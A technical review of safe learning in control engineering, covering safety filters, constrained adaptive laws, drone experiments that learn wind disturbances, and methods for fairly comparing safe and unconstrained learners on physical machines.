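| Method | Cart-pole | Quadrotor | Quadruped |
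|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 478.6 (74) | 0.6 (2,437) | 601.5 (1,896) |
| Simplex filter | 384.5 (0) | 17.5 (50) | 1,880.5 (0.2) |
| Barrier-function filter | 448.2 (44) | 132.4 (877) | 12.9 (17,502) |
| AutoSafe | 477.7 (0) | 740.8 (0) | 2,015.2 (0) |

The quadrotor result is the strongest evidence against abrupt corrections. Simplex and AutoSafe share a fallback controller and differ mainly in how they hand over control, yet Simplex scored 17.5 and AutoSafe 740.8. Having a built-in controller apparently doesn't fully explain AutoSafe's success, because another method that always added the learner's action to a safe controller's action scored only 0.4. On the quadruped, the gap between AutoSafe and Simplex is smaller than the variation between runs. The barrier-function filter did collapse there, but it also failed to prevent more than 17,000 violations, which suggests a poor barrier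 function as much as an abrupt one.

Still, at least one hard filter scored higher than the unfiltered learner on three of the four tasks. On the quadrotor, both did, but the unfiltered learner had learned almost nothing. On the quadruped, Simplex scored three times as high as the unfiltered learner, and on the fourth task, control of blood glucose, it had the best score of all. The cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, was the only task where both hard filters reduced reward compared with the unfiltered learner, by about 20% for Simplex and 6% for the barrier function. AutoSafe reduced it by 0.2%, well within the variation between runs.

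In a separate cart-pole simulation, the task was to balance the pole with the cart at the centre, 10 centimetres away or 20 centimetres away, but the fallback controller always pulled the cart to the centre. With hard switching, the learner needed fewer and fewer interventions at first, but for the two off-centre targets the decline stopped after about 20,000 steps, just as the critic's errors rose sharply. With blending, the learner kept relying less on the fallback for all three targets. Abrupt switching therefore seems most harmful when the task keeps the machine near the filter's threshold and the fallback works against the task. The filter may have caused no such trouble in the earlier car experiments because slowing down near a wall is roughly what a good driver would do.

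The disagreement with the 2024 drone study may also be smaller than it looks. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues replaced unsafe actions with the nearest safe action, whereas Simplex switches to a separate fallback. They also based the learner's penalty on how far each proposed action was from a safe one. Both choices give the learner some of the information that hard switching removes. No one has run their method and AutoSafe on the same drone.

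Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart-pole at 50 hertz. In three runs it improved at the task without a violation and relied less on the fallback as it learned. They ran no other method on the hardware, so the evidence for its advantage over hard switching comes only from simulation.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

A fallback that can make some progress on the task should interfere with it less than one that only brakes. SOOPER, the method Wendl and colleagues used on the race car, starts from a cautious policy that already does the whole task moderately well. Before each action, it adds the safety cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the car takes the learner's action and then follows the cautious policy to the end. If the sum is below the budget, the car takes the learner's action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes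 over.

Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the budget is 10 and the car has used 4. The model predicts that the car will use 3 more, and SOOPER adds 2 because predictions for this part of the track are uncertain. The total of 9 is within the budget, so SOOPER allows the action. If the predictions were less certain and SOOPER added 4, the total would be 11 and the cautious policy would take over, even though the model still predicted 3. As data accumulate, the additions shrink and the learner keeps control for longer.

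The learner must also learn that triggering the fallback is undesirable. It trains on practice runs in its learned model of the car, each of which ends where the cautious policy would take over. The learner then receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would have earned from there, so it learns to avoid the fallback only when it can do better itself. When Wendl and colleagues removed these endings in simulation experiments, the learner continued to incur high safety costs because the practice runs did not show when the fallback would take over.

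Prior knowledge also sped up learning. In one simulated task the robot had to reach a goal half as wide as the one its cautious policy had trained on. SOOPER learned this faster than a rival method that started from the same policy but simply braked whenever an action looked unsafe. Two versions that started with an untrained policy failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even though one of them had the cautious policy as its fallback. So a good starting policy mattered at least as much as a good fallback. (The rival also used a different rule for deciding when to intervene, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of braking.)

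The race car is one of the few cases in which a reinforcement learner trained on real hardware. It ran at 60 control steps per second, with delays in both its actuators and its position measurements. The team ran two experiments of five repetitions each. In the first, described earlier, the cautious policy came from a simulator, and the car roughly doubled that policy's reward. In the second, the same simulator-trained policy drove the real car for 25,000 recorded steps, roughly ten minutes. The team then trained a new cautious policy on these recordings, penalising it for entering situations the recordings did not cover. The car again improved on its starting policy and stayed within the budget.

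The learner doubled the reward of the cautious policy, which shows that safe learning on hardware can be better than not learning at all. The team trained no unconstrained learner on the car, so the experiments do not show how much faster or better the car could have learned without the budget.

### Learning the disturbance

A designer can also make the filter itself less strict as data come in. The idea goes back at least to the 2014 work of Akametalu and colleagues on reachability-based safe learning. They treat all model error as a disturbance, compute the states that are safe under the worst disturbance they consider possible, and use a Gaussian process to learn the actual disturbance. When learning narrows the range of possible disturbances, the safe set grows, and the filter intervenes later and less often.

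In the earlier carriage example, data that raised the guaranteed braking from 15 to 18 metres per second squared cut the planned stopping distance from 27 to 22.5 millimetres. This removes two-thirds of the margin without adding risk, provided the measurements cover the conditions the carriage will meet. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also reduced the margin for their real drone, but they did so by ignoring the largest model errors, so their filter could occasionally be wrong.

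The range narrows only where the learner has data, and the filter keeps the machine away from the states where a smaller margin would be most useful. The safe set therefore has to grow step by step, as in safe gain tuning. A change in the machine can also make the learned range wrong. If a heavier payload reduces the true braking to 16 metres per second squared, the carriage needs 25 millimetres to stop, and a filter that still allows only 22.5 millimetres will let it hit the end stop.

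## Constraining an adaptive controller that updates continuously

Because an adaptive law changes its estimate at every control step, engineers have to build constraints into the law. Some slow learning, and others leave a permanent tracking error. A separate safety filter can do more harm than any of these constraints if the learner accounts for the filter's effect incorrectly.

### A law that follows the error

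Suppose a carriage should follow a moving reference while an unknown load drags it back at θ millimetres per second. The controller reacts to the tracking error e and also adds a compensation based on θ̂, its estimate of the load. The error then changes as

de/dt = −10e + φ(θ − θ̂)

The regressor φ is the known signal that the unknown parameter multiplies. For friction proportional to speed it would be the speed, and for a constant load it is simply 1. The simplest adaptive law changes the estimate in proportion to the tracking error:

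dθ̂/dt = γφe

where γ is the adaptation gain. If the carriage lags, the estimate rises until the lag disappears.

Let the true load be 2 and the regressor 1. Without learning, the carriage would lag permanently by 0.2 millimetres. With a gain of 10 and an estimate that starts at zero, the error peaks at about 0.17 millimetres, falls to 0.02 millimetres after 2.3 seconds and then approaches zero.

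A higher gain speeds up adaptation, but above 25 the estimate starts to overshoot and oscillate, and the oscillation dies away at the same rate however high the gain is. At a gain of 400, the estimate climbs to 2.9 before it turns back, and the carriage runs about 0.03 millimetres ahead of its reference. The average error may still be smaller than at 25, but if the reference goes right up to an end stop, a carriage running ahead of it could hit the stop. Real machines also have delays and flexible parts, which make the oscillation worse. The speed of the feedback loop, which is the 10 in the first equation, therefore limits how fast the learner can safely adapt.

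### Four ways to restrain the estimate

**Projection** limits drift by keeping the estimate within a bounded set, such as 0 to 3. While a brake holds the carriage still, a sensor offset of 0.01 millimetres adds 0.1 to the estimate every second, or 6 in a minute, and the carriage lurches when the brake releases. Projection stops the estimate at 3. It does not slow adaptation or increase final error as long as the true value lies inside the set. If the engineer had set the upper bound too low, at 1.5, the carriage would lag permanently by 0.05 millimetres.

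The bound can also take effect gradually. In *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions*, Lawan, Han and colleagues (2026) start to slow the growth of the parameter estimates when their size reaches a chosen value Θ, and stop it completely at Θ + ε. They assume that the ideal parameters are no larger than Θ, so the engineer has to know roughly how large those parameters can be.

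A **dead zone** switches learning off while the error is smaller than a threshold, so that the law does not adjust the estimate to fit measurement noise. With a threshold of 0.03 millimetres, the estimate does not drift in the brake example. Learning is as fast as before until the error falls below the threshold, and then it stops, leaving the carriage with an error just under 0.03 millimetres. If adaptation speed is defined as the time to reach an error of 0.02 millimetres, the controller never meets that criterion.

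**Leakage** pulls the estimate steadily back towards zero:

dθ̂/dt = γφe − σθ̂

Leakage also prevents drift, and it needs no prior bound on the parameter. But some error must remain to replace what leaks away. With a gain of 10 and leakage σ of 0.1, an estimate of 2 loses 0.2 per second, and offsetting that loss takes a constant error of about 0.02 millimetres (more precisely 0.018, because the estimate settles slightly below 2). This is about a tenth of the error without learning, and waiting longer does not reduce it. The leak barely affects how quickly the carriage settles, but the estimate decays when there is no signal to learn from. After ten idle seconds it has fallen to 37% of its value, and the controller has to relearn the rest.

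Raising the gain reduces the error that leakage leaves only if the leakage term does not grow with the gain. Lawan and colleagues multiply the leakage term by the gain too, which in the carriage example would leave an error of 0.1 millimetres at any gain. Their estimate grows with the absolute size of the error, so it could never fall without leakage. They write that dropping the leakage and using a compensator that switches abruptly would drive the error to zero when no limit is active, but that the switching causes chattering that can damage the actuators.

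A rate cap limits how fast the estimate can change. If the estimate in the carriage example can move by at most 0.5 per second, the error takes about 3.9 seconds to fall to 0.02, compared with 2.3 seconds without the cap. The final error is still zero unless the load keeps changing faster than the cap allows.

A rate cap also prevents sudden changes in the estimate from upsetting the controller's plan. A motor's torque changes its speed, and only then its position, so a controller that enforces a position limit has to use the estimate to plan an intermediate speed. In *Adaptive Override Control under High-Relative-Degree Nonovershooting Constraints*, Lyu, Krstic and colleagues (2025) bound the size of a violation using two terms, one that grows with the largest error in the estimate and another that grows with how fast the estimate changes. One of their laws divides each update by a term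 that grows with the regressor, which keeps the rate below γ/ν times the initial estimation error, where ν is a design constant. With γ = 2, ν = 4 and an estimate that starts 0.5 too low, the estimate never changes by more than 0.25 per second.

Capping the adaptation speed does not always make the machine safer, because a controller that adapts slowly also keeps a wrong estimate for longer. In simulations by Lyu and colleagues, the constraint violation did not depend on the adaptation gain in the way the bound predicts. The bound is also loose. For their standard settings and an initial estimate of 9.5 instead of 10, it allows the output to exceed a limit of 1.5 by 5 units.

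### A constrained law that converged faster

*State and Input Constrained Model Reference Adaptive Control* (Ghosh and Bhasin, 2022) compares a constrained adaptive law with a classical one in simulation. Both laws adjust the feedback gains until the machine behaves like a reference model, a set of equations that describes how the machine should respond to a command. The classical law, which has the same form as the carriage's, changes each gain in proportion to the tracking error times the signal that the gain multiplies. It does not limit the state or the command.

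The constrained law clips each command at a maximum. It also keeps the tracking error below a limit k by learning faster as the error approaches it. For a single parameter, the law is

dθ̂/dt = γφ [ e/(k² − e²) + e_d ]

The first term grows without bound as e approaches k. The second uses e_d, the tracking error minus the part that the clipping caused.

In a simulation of a machine with seven state variables and two inputs, the constrained law kept the tracking error below the required limit of 0.5, but the classical law did not. The constrained law also converged faster, so at face value the safety constraint sped up learning.

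It is hard to say whether the tuning was fair. Ghosh and Bhasin write in their introduction that the adaptation rate was unchanged, but they list a gain of 5 for the constrained law and 25 for the classical one. The barrier term raises the constrained law's effective gain. With k = 0.5 and equal weight on every part of the error, that gain is 5 × (1/0.25 + 1) = 25 when the error is close to zero, about 61 at an error of 0.4, and 110 at 0.45. The actual weighting may differ, which would change these figures. By this calculation, the constrained law never learned more slowly than the classical one and learned much faster when the error was large.

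Ghosh and Bhasin also observe that a higher gain generally improves tracking for both laws but causes more oscillation. The classical law might therefore have matched the constrained law with a higher gain, although it already exceeded the control-effort limit. The constrained law converged faster even though it had less force available.

The final errors are less informative because both reference commands decay towards zero. Any controller that stabilises the machine eventually brings it to rest close to its model's state, whether or not it has learned the right parameters. A better test would use a command that keeps changing, give both laws the same limit on force and try each over the same range of gains. The simulation does show that a limit on the error need not slow an adaptive law, probably because the gain is higher near the limit. An engineer could also use a higher gain in an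 adaptive law that has no error limit.

### When the learner adapts against the filter

An adaptive law updates its estimates of the machine's parameters from every tracking error. A safety filter also causes tracking errors, because it restricts how closely the machine can follow its reference. If the adaptive law does not separate these errors from the others, it raises its estimate of the load even though the load has not changed.

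Suppose a filter holds the carriage 0.05 millimetres behind its reference for 8 seconds. With a gain of 10, the estimate rises by 10 × 0.05 × 8 = 4, from 2, the correct value, to 6. The extra compensation has no effect until the filter stops blocking it. The carriage then overshoots its reference by about 0.33 millimetres, nearly seven times the original error. Projecting the estimate onto the range from 0 to 3 would have reduced the overshoot to about 0.08 millimetres.

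Lawan and colleagues produced this failure in a May 2026 simulation of a seven-joint robot arm. The arm had to yield to a person's push as if it were a mass on a damped spring. The controller's model of the arm left out friction, and its parameters were off by up to 50%. A filter enforced limits on joint position and speed and, where possible, on torque. The push came between the fifth and seventh seconds and peaked at about 32 newtons.

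Two learners used the same filter and adaptive compensation and differed only in the error they learned from. One learned from the difference between the arm's motion and the ideal response to a push. When the filter restrained the arm, this difference grew, and the learner adapted to counteract the filter. Once the arm was clear of its limits, the accumulated correction produced a burst of rapid torque oscillations, some of which exceeded the torque limit.

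The other learner used a reference model driven by the filter's output. If the filter commands the arm to slow down, the reference slows down too, so a learning error appears only when the arm doesn't respond to the filtered command as it should. In the carriage example, the learning error would stay at zero for all 8 seconds and the estimate would stay at 2. The carriage would still be 0.05 millimetres from its original reference, which is the error the limit itself causes. In the simulation, this learner kept its torques smooth and tracked the ideal response more closely throughout the push.

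The oscillation therefore came from how the team connected the learner to the filter, and changing the learning signal removed it without loosening any limit. Ghosh and Bhasin used a partial version of this remedy in 2022, subtracting the effect of clipping from one of the two errors in their law. Lawan and colleagues did not test an adaptive learner without the filter, so their results don't isolate the filter's effect on tracking. Their third controller tracked worst of all, but it had neither learning nor a filter. They leave hardware tests to future work.

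### When the override switches learning off

An engineer might instead pause learning whenever the filter intervenes. This prevents false learning, but a machine that works close to its limits then learns very little. Lyu and colleagues do the opposite and let the learner adapt only while the safety override is in control.

Their override controller computes the smallest command that it calculates to be safe, and the machine receives the larger of this command and the nominal controller's. The adaptive law is based on the equations of motion under the override, so they switch it off while the machine is following the nominal controller. In one of their 2025 simulations, the override only delayed learning. The estimate stayed at its initial value for the first 0.8 seconds and then converged to the true value, and the violation shrank as it converged.

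If the initial estimate is poor, learning may never start. Suppose the machine is safe only with a command of at least 10, but the override outputs 6 because its estimate is wrong, while the nominal controller outputs 8. The machine receives the unsafe command of 8. Because 8 is more than 6, the rule treats the nominal controller as the safer of the two and keeps learning off, so the estimate never improves. Lyu and colleagues simulate such a case, in which the system carries out the unsafe nominal command indefinitely.

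They suggest choosing the settings and the initial estimate so that the override is safer than the nominal controller at the start, and acknowledge that this restricts the designer. A learner that used the machine's measured motion whichever controller was active would avoid the deadlock. An engineer can recognize the deadlock when the estimate does not move at all while the machine is breaking a limit.

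### Learning the wind in flight

Two sets of experiments on real drones tested a continuous learner inside a safety filter. In *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2025) commanded a 38-gram quadrotor to follow a circle of radius 0.8 metres while a barrier-function filter had to keep it at least 1 metre from the centre. The reference was always inside the forbidden zone, so the drone could at best follow the zone's edge. A fan blew air across part of the circle at 18 kilometres per hour.

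The filter used a simple model of the drone and a small neural network that predicted the wind's effect. One version trained the network only during the flight, on the most recent 10 seconds of data. Another used a network trained in advance on 350 seconds of recorded flight. The comparison methods were the same kind of filter without learning and two adaptive laws that estimated the wind as a few unknown constants.

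The table gives averages over the strong-wind stretches of 10 flights. Distances are measured from the edge of the forbidden zone, either inward or outward.

| Filter | Time in violation | Mean distance from edge | Mean distance after the first 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning, no wind | 0% | 6.5 cm | 6.4 cm |
| No learning | 31.1% | 9.0 cm | 8.3 cm |
| Adaptive law, constant wind term | 45.4% | 4.5 cm | 4.5 cm |
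| Adaptive law, wind term varies with position | 47.2% | 4.7 cm | 4.8 cm |
| Network trained in flight | 35.3% | 7.1 cm | 4.3 cm |
| Network trained in advance | 15.9% | 4.4 cm | 4.2 cm |

After a minute, the drone that learned in flight followed the edge about as closely as the one trained in advance. But over the whole flight, it spent more time in violation of the limit than the drone that did not learn at all. Its worst excursions were also deeper, corresponding to about 33 centimetres inside the limit, compared with 19 without learning. Pan and colleagues attribute this to a learning delay, since the filter has to use the previous network while the next one trains, and the early networks are inaccurate.

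The flight itself may have lengthened the delay. One lap took 12.6 seconds and the drone met strong wind on only a quarter of it, so the data contained little wind. The 10-second memory was also shorter than a lap, which means that the measurements from any one spot had left the memory before the drone returned there. (The filter did keep earlier networks and blended them with the latest.)

### Why learning runs more slowly than control

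Pan and colleagues accept this delay to keep the control loop fast. At 100 control steps per second, the filter has 10 milliseconds for each step. The comparison adaptive laws update their estimate within the control step, using a stored stretch of recent data. A step took 9.9 milliseconds with half a second of data, just within the limit, but 51 milliseconds with 10 seconds of data, which would have limited the filter to about 20 steps a second.

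Separating the two tasks removes this conflict. The network trained alongside the controller, taking 1.3 seconds to learn from 10 seconds of data, while each control step took 2.4 milliseconds. The filter always had a model to use, even if it was a second or two old. The drone could therefore react to its own position within 10 milliseconds, but needed a second or more to react to a change in the wind.

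*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, October 2026) extended this arrangement to three speeds. The filter runs 100 times a second, the system recalculates how wrong the current network might be ten times a second, and the network updates twice a second. To estimate the error, the system collects the network's prediction errors over roughly the last second, weights recent ones more heavily, and finds the value that 90% of them do not exceed. The filter must then keep the drone safe for any model error up to that size.

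The controller adds a safety margin that can grow within about a second, long before a new network is ready. If the wind changes, the prediction errors rise, and the drone stays further from the constraint boundary until the network has adapted. This extra distance keeps the drone from violating its constraints even when learning is slow.

Simulations of the same task in both papers suggest how much the margin degrades performance. A robot had to stay outside a sphere while an unknown force pulled it in, pushed it away or alternated between the two. Each distance below is an average over ten runs, excluding the first 20 seconds of each, with a network trained during the run.

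| Force | 2025, no margin: violation time | 2025: distance from limit | 2026, with margin: violation time | 2026: distance from limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling | 46.8% | 0.02 m | 0% | 0.05 m |
| Pushing | 37.7% | 0.03 m | 0% | 0.06 m |
| Alternating | 52.3% | 0.04 m | 0% | 0.18 m |

Avoiding violations added 3 centimetres to the tracking error under a steady force. It added 14 centimetres under the alternating force, because the network was never quite up to date and the margin could not shrink as far. The two filters also differed in how abruptly they braked near the limit, so the margin may not account for the whole difference.

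### A stronger wind and a later start

In the 2026 hardware experiments, three large fans produced a wind of 7.6 metres per second. The drone followed a 25-second figure-eight that passed within about 0.8 metres of the centres of two obstacles, and the filter had to keep it 1 metre away from them. Each flight lasted 150 seconds, and the memory now held up to 60 seconds of data, more than two laps.

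Two versions learned in flight with no earlier training. One began to train its network after about 4 seconds of data and the other after 20. Two more used networks trained in advance, one on 150 seconds of recorded flight and the other on 300. The table gives averages over five flights.

| Filter | Time in violation | Mean distance from obstacle limit |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, no learning, no wind | 0% | 0.13 m |
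| Robust, no learning | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive law, constant wind term | 53.0% | 0.06 m |
| Adaptive law, wind term varies with position | 53.1% | 0.06 m |
| Trained in flight, after 4 s of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Trained in flight, after 20 s of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Trained in advance, 150 s | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Trained in advance, 300 s | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

The robust filter allows for the largest disturbance it has estimated rather than learning a model of the wind. It was the safest in the wind but kept the drone 14 centimetres further from the obstacles than it did in still air. The learner that waited for 20 seconds of data removed about four-fifths of that extra distance, but its time in violation rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 seconds per flight.

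Waiting longer before the first update improved both measures. The early starter spent about 2.1 seconds of each flight in violation, and its deepest violations correspond to about 12 centimetres inside the limit, compared with half a centimetre for the late starter. The early starter also stayed slightly further from the obstacles on average. Its first network was trained on only four seconds of flight, about a sixth of a lap, which covered a small part of the wind. The extra 16 seconds without learning therefore did not worsen the averages. Even with the late start, the network's predictions did not closely match the measured wind until about 35 seconds into the flight.

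More training did not always help. Of the four versions with a network, the one trained on 300 seconds of earlier data flew closest to the obstacles, closer than the robust filter in still air. But it spent more than three times as long over the safety limit as the version trained on 150 seconds. It had probably become accurate enough to shrink the margin so far that small errors carried the drone over the limit.

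Neither paper reports tracking error. Because the references passed through the forbidden zones, a drone closer to the limit was usually also closer to its reference, but distance from the limit is only a rough substitute for tracking error. Every learner in these experiments had a safety filter, so the results show how much learning helps a filtered drone but not how much the filter slows a learner.

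In the 2026 paper, Pan and colleagues claim a guarantee of safety with a stated probability, and small violations are compatible with a 90% confidence level. But the margin used in flight relies on an approximation, because it estimates the true effect of the wind from successive noisy measurements of the drone's speed. They also derive a margin that avoids this approximation by assuming known limits on how quickly the disturbance and the motion can change. They tested this second margin only in simulation. With the steady pulling force, it increased the mean distance from the limit over the whole run from 0.16 to 1.10 metres. With the alternating force, the distance rose from 0.36 to 2.62 metres, compared with 1.59 metres for the robust filter, which learns nothing. Neither margin caused violations in these simulations, so the second gave a stronger proof but no detectable improvement in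 safety.

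## Measuring adaptation speed and final error on a physical machine

In the wind experiments, every learner flew with a safety filter, and the rotary drive team ran only its safe method on hardware. Neither experiment can show how much enforcing safety affected adaptation speed or final error, because that requires comparing learners with and without enforcement on the same machine. This comparison is difficult because machines drift between runs, an unconstrained learner may wreck the equipment, and the result can change with the definition of speed or error.

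### Before the first run

The experimenter should fix the task, the limits and the starting controller before collecting any data. The task includes each run's starting state. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveling the Playing Field* that hovering from the target position is a very different task from recovering from a large displacement and then hovering. For each limit, the experimenter should record the threshold, the sensor and how strictly the limit applies (at every step, with a stated probability or on average). The sensor should preferably be one that the learner does not use, such as a motion-capture system, because a drone that misjudges its own position will also miscount its violations.

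Both learners should begin with the same safe controller and the same data. Wendl and colleagues gave every method the same starting policy in their simulated comparisons. If the unconstrained learner starts from nothing, its slow start will look like a benefit of safety. If only the safe learner needs preliminary data, the trials that produce those data should count toward its adaptation time. On the grinding machine described earlier, the search took 5 experiments, after 41 preliminary ones.

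Unequal tuning can also create a difference unrelated to safety. Kunapuli and colleagues reviewed comparisons between learned and classical drone controllers. The learned ones often had up to three advantages: optimization for a stated objective, training on the motions used in the test, and a preview of the reference. The classical ones often had gains set by hand while hovering. The team then tuned a classical controller's eight gains automatically, with the same objective, motions and preview as the learned controller. In simulation, the two performed about equally. On an ordinary quadrotor, the learned controller scored 14.2 out of 15 and the classical one 13.4. On a quadrotor with an arm, the learned controller scored 13.6 and the classical one 13.8.

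A safe learner and its unconstrained version can be tuned equally in two ways. Giving both the same learning rate and amount of exploration isolates the effect of enforcing safety, but the shared values may suit one learner better. Tuning each separately with the same number of attempts compares them at their best. Any attempts used to tune the safe learner's extra settings, such as its safety margin, should count toward that number.

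The unconstrained learner also needs a sensible way to learn from failure. Stenger and Abel (2022), in *Benchmark of Bayesian Optimization and Metaheuristics for Control Engineering Tuning Problems*, compared optimizers on ten simulated tuning problems, seven of which included settings that made the simulation crash. By default, a crash usually received a fixed bad score. They replaced this score with a pessimistic prediction based on the successful trials and limited it to be no worse than the worst of those trials. With one common version of Bayesian optimization, the change improved the median result on six of the seven problems. On an inverted pendulum with two gains, the shortfall from the best known result after 50 trials fell from 72% of random search's shortfall to 13%. A badly chosen crash penalty can slow the unconstrained learner, which makes the performance lost to safety constraints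 look smaller than it is.

### Running both learners on one machine

To measure adaptation, the experimenter has to change the machine repeatably, for example by bolting on a weight, switching on a fan or adding a brake with known drag. This is easy in simulation. *safe-control-gym* (2021), a benchmark for safe learning with explicit constraints, can disturb the commands, the state or the simulated machine's inertia. On a physical machine, the experimenter can check that the change is repeatable by running the fixed starting controller with and without it. If an added load raises that controller's error by 0.8 millimetres on Monday and 0.5 millimetres on Tuesday, learning controllers tested on those two days have different changes to adapt to.

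The order of runs matters because machines drift. Suppose warming oil lowers any controller's error by 0.01 millimetres per run. If five unconstrained runs follow five safe ones, the unconstrained learner will appear 0.05 millimetres more accurate because of the oil alone. If the experimenter instead runs the learners in pairs and tosses a coin for the order within each pair, the oil can bias the average by at most 0.01 millimetres, and it is equally likely to favour either learner. Both runs in a pair should use the same targets and the same initial trials. Before each run, the experimenter must also erase what the learner learned in earlier runs.

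Damage from one run can affect the next, even when the runs are in random order. If the unconstrained learner bends a propeller and the safe learner flies next, the safe learner has to fly with the damage. Short runs of the starting controller before and after each learning run can reveal such damage, as well as a warm motor, a worn bearing or a weak battery. The experimenter should decide in advance how much this controller's error may change before someone has to repair, cool or recharge the machine.

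One run of each learner is not enough, because runs can differ a great deal even on the same machine. Stenger and Abel tested two ways of handling crashes that should be equivalent on a problem that never crashes. On one such problem, however, the median shortfall over ten runs was 40% of random search's with one method and 102% with the other.

The log should contain the proposed action, the applied action, the time and size of every violation, and every human intervention. An operator who presses the emergency stop just before the machine hits a wall is partly constraining the "unconstrained" learner. The log should record the frequency and size of violations separately, because a total can hide the difference between many mild violations and one serious one. In experiments with a physical race car, Vignola and colleagues measured the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions. Four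 collisions that each bring the car to a stop from 1 metre per second lose as much energy in total as one from 2 metres per second, but the single faster collision may do more damage.

### When the unconstrained learner could break the machine

The race car could withstand hitting tyres, so Vignola and colleagues could run a less cautious learner on the hardware in 2026. Both learners started from recordings of real driving and used several learned estimates of the safety cost. The safe learner had to keep every estimate within the limit, while the other had to keep only their average within it. In three runs of each, the safe learner improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, while the less cautious one incurred higher safety costs during training. Because the less cautious learner was also constrained, the experiment tested the value of allowing for model error but could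 not show the limit's full effect on performance.

A single bad trial could destroy a robot arm or a large drone, so the experimenter needs a substitute for the unconstrained run. Each of the usual substitutes changes what the result means.

*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a safe learner with an unconstrained one in simulation, where any number of crashes is allowed. The safe learner reached similar final performance and learned about as fast or faster. On an air-hockey task with a robot arm, the unconstrained learner could not learn at all, and the paper leaves it out of that comparison. Results should include such a failure, because omitting it removes the task on which safety helped most.

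A difference measured in simulation may not hold on the machine, because the simulator's errors can affect the two learners differently. Kunapuli and colleagues trained drone controllers in a simulator without motor delays or thrust limits, then tested them in one that included both. The learned controller's position error was 0.86 metres, compared with 0.16 metres for a version trained with the delays and limits. For the classical controller, the corresponding errors were 0.23 and 0.18 metres. An experimenter can check a simulator by running the safe learner in simulation and on the machine. If the two learning curves agree, the simulated curve for the unconstrained learner is more believable. However, the check does not cover states beyond the safety limit, because the safe learner never visits them.

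**A virtual limit** is a line set in software with free space behind it, such as a line 2 metres in front of a wall. Both learners run on the real machine, and the unconstrained one can cross the line harmlessly. This comparison can measure the error caused by the limit and by the safe learner's caution. It leaves out the repairs and lost time that hitting a real wall would cause, so it understates the harm of unconstrained learning. The experimenter also has to decide whether a crossing ends the trial, because ending it can train the unconstrained learner to avoid the line. Virtual limits work well for position but are harder to use for vibration, because a machine that shakes past a low limit may quickly reach a damaging level.

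A tether can catch a falling drone, but it adds weight and drag. A 4-gram cord is more than a tenth of the weight of the 38-gram drone in the wind experiments. The experimenter should therefore test both learners with the tether attached, and the result applies to the tethered machine. The experimenter should also log a violation each time the tether goes taut, because it prevents the large errors that would have followed.

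A looser outer limit keeps some protection for both learners. Suppose the safe learner must stay within 0.95 metres of the centre and the other within 1.2. The experiment then measures how much speed and accuracy are lost by tightening the limit from 1.2 to 0.95 metres. Comparing the safe learner's final error with the best error possible within the outer limit gives a lower bound on the total loss in final accuracy, because that best error cannot be lower than the unconstrained optimum. The experiment gives no such bound on the loss in speed, because the outer limit may itself help or hinder learning. Trying more than one outer limit is useful. If accuracy improves when the limit moves from 0.95 to 1.05 metres but stays the same from 1.05 to 1.2, a still looser limit would probably change little.

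### Three measures of adaptation speed

Let e(t) be the tracking error at time t after learning starts or conditions change, with E₀ the error at the beginning and E_end the final error. Three measures of speed are common:

- The time to a fixed error ε is the earliest t from which e stays at or below ε.
- The time to a fraction p of the learner's own improvement is the earliest t from which e stays at or below E_end + (1 − p)(E₀ − E_end).
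- The excess area is ∫ [e(t) − E_end] dt over the whole test, the total error in excess of the learner's own final level.

Suppose that after t cycles of a repeated movement, the unconstrained learner's error is 1.0 + 9 exp(−t/10) millimetres and the safe learner's is 1.1 + 8.9 exp(−t/20) millimetres, so both start at 10 millimetres. An error curve of the form E_end + a exp(−t/τ), where E_end is the final error, falls to ε after τ ln[a/(ε − E_end)] cycles. Its excess area, the area between the curve and E_end, is aτ.

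| Measure | Unconstrained | Safe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles to an error of 2.0 | 22 | 46 | 2.1 |
| Cycles to an error of 1.2 | 38 | 90 | 2.4 |
| Cycles to an error of 1.05 | 52 | never | none |
| Cycles to 90% of own improvement | 23 | 46 | 2.0 |
| Excess area (millimetre-cycles) | 90 | 178 | 2.0 |

The safe learner takes about twice as long by most of these measures, but it never reaches a target below its final error of 1.1. For targets near that level, the time to reach the target depends on both its slower learning and its larger final error. Experimenters should therefore choose the target based on what the machine's user needs, before seeing the curves, and also report times for at least one easier target. If a learner never reaches the target, they should report "not within 200 cycles", or however long the test lasted, because leaving that run out of the average would make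 the learner look faster.

Timing how long a learner takes to achieve a given fraction of its own total improvement separates speed from final accuracy, but it can make a poor learner look good. A third learner with an error of 5 + 5 exp(−t/10) also needs 23 cycles to reach its 90% mark, where its error is still 5.5 millimetres. In the 2024 drone simulations, the safe learner's advantage over the unpenalised baseline fell from tenfold to 2.5-fold when the threshold changed from a fraction of each learner's own score to a fixed score.

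Excess area uses the whole curve, so it depends less on the experimenter's choice of threshold, but it ignores the difference between the two final errors. If we instead sum all error above 1.0 millimetres, the safe learner's total after N cycles is 178 + 0.1N, while the other's stays at about 90. This sum is the regret relative to a controller with an error of 1.0. After 880 cycles, the permanent difference of 0.1 has added as much to the safe learner's total as its slower start did. If the load changes every 100 cycles, adaptation speed matters far more than the final 0.1 millimetres, but if the machine runs unchanged for months, the reverse is true.

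Measured error curves are noisy, so the error can fall below the target for a single cycle by chance. One remedy is to apply the measures to a running median, say over five cycles. The experimenter should use the same smoothing for both learners, because a longer median makes a learner appear to reach the target later.

### Machine time, trials and computing time

The number of cycles doesn't measure how long the user has to wait. Suppose each cycle in the example takes 5 seconds. The unconstrained learner then needs 110 seconds of machine time to reach an error of 2.0, and the safe learner needs 230. If the unconstrained learner also computes for 1 second after each cycle and the safe learner for 10, the totals are 132 and 690 seconds. Two crashes that each take 5 minutes to clear would raise the unconstrained learner's total to 732 seconds, slightly more than the safe learner's. A slower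 computer would reverse the order again, so separate figures for trials, machine time, computing and resets are more useful than a single total.

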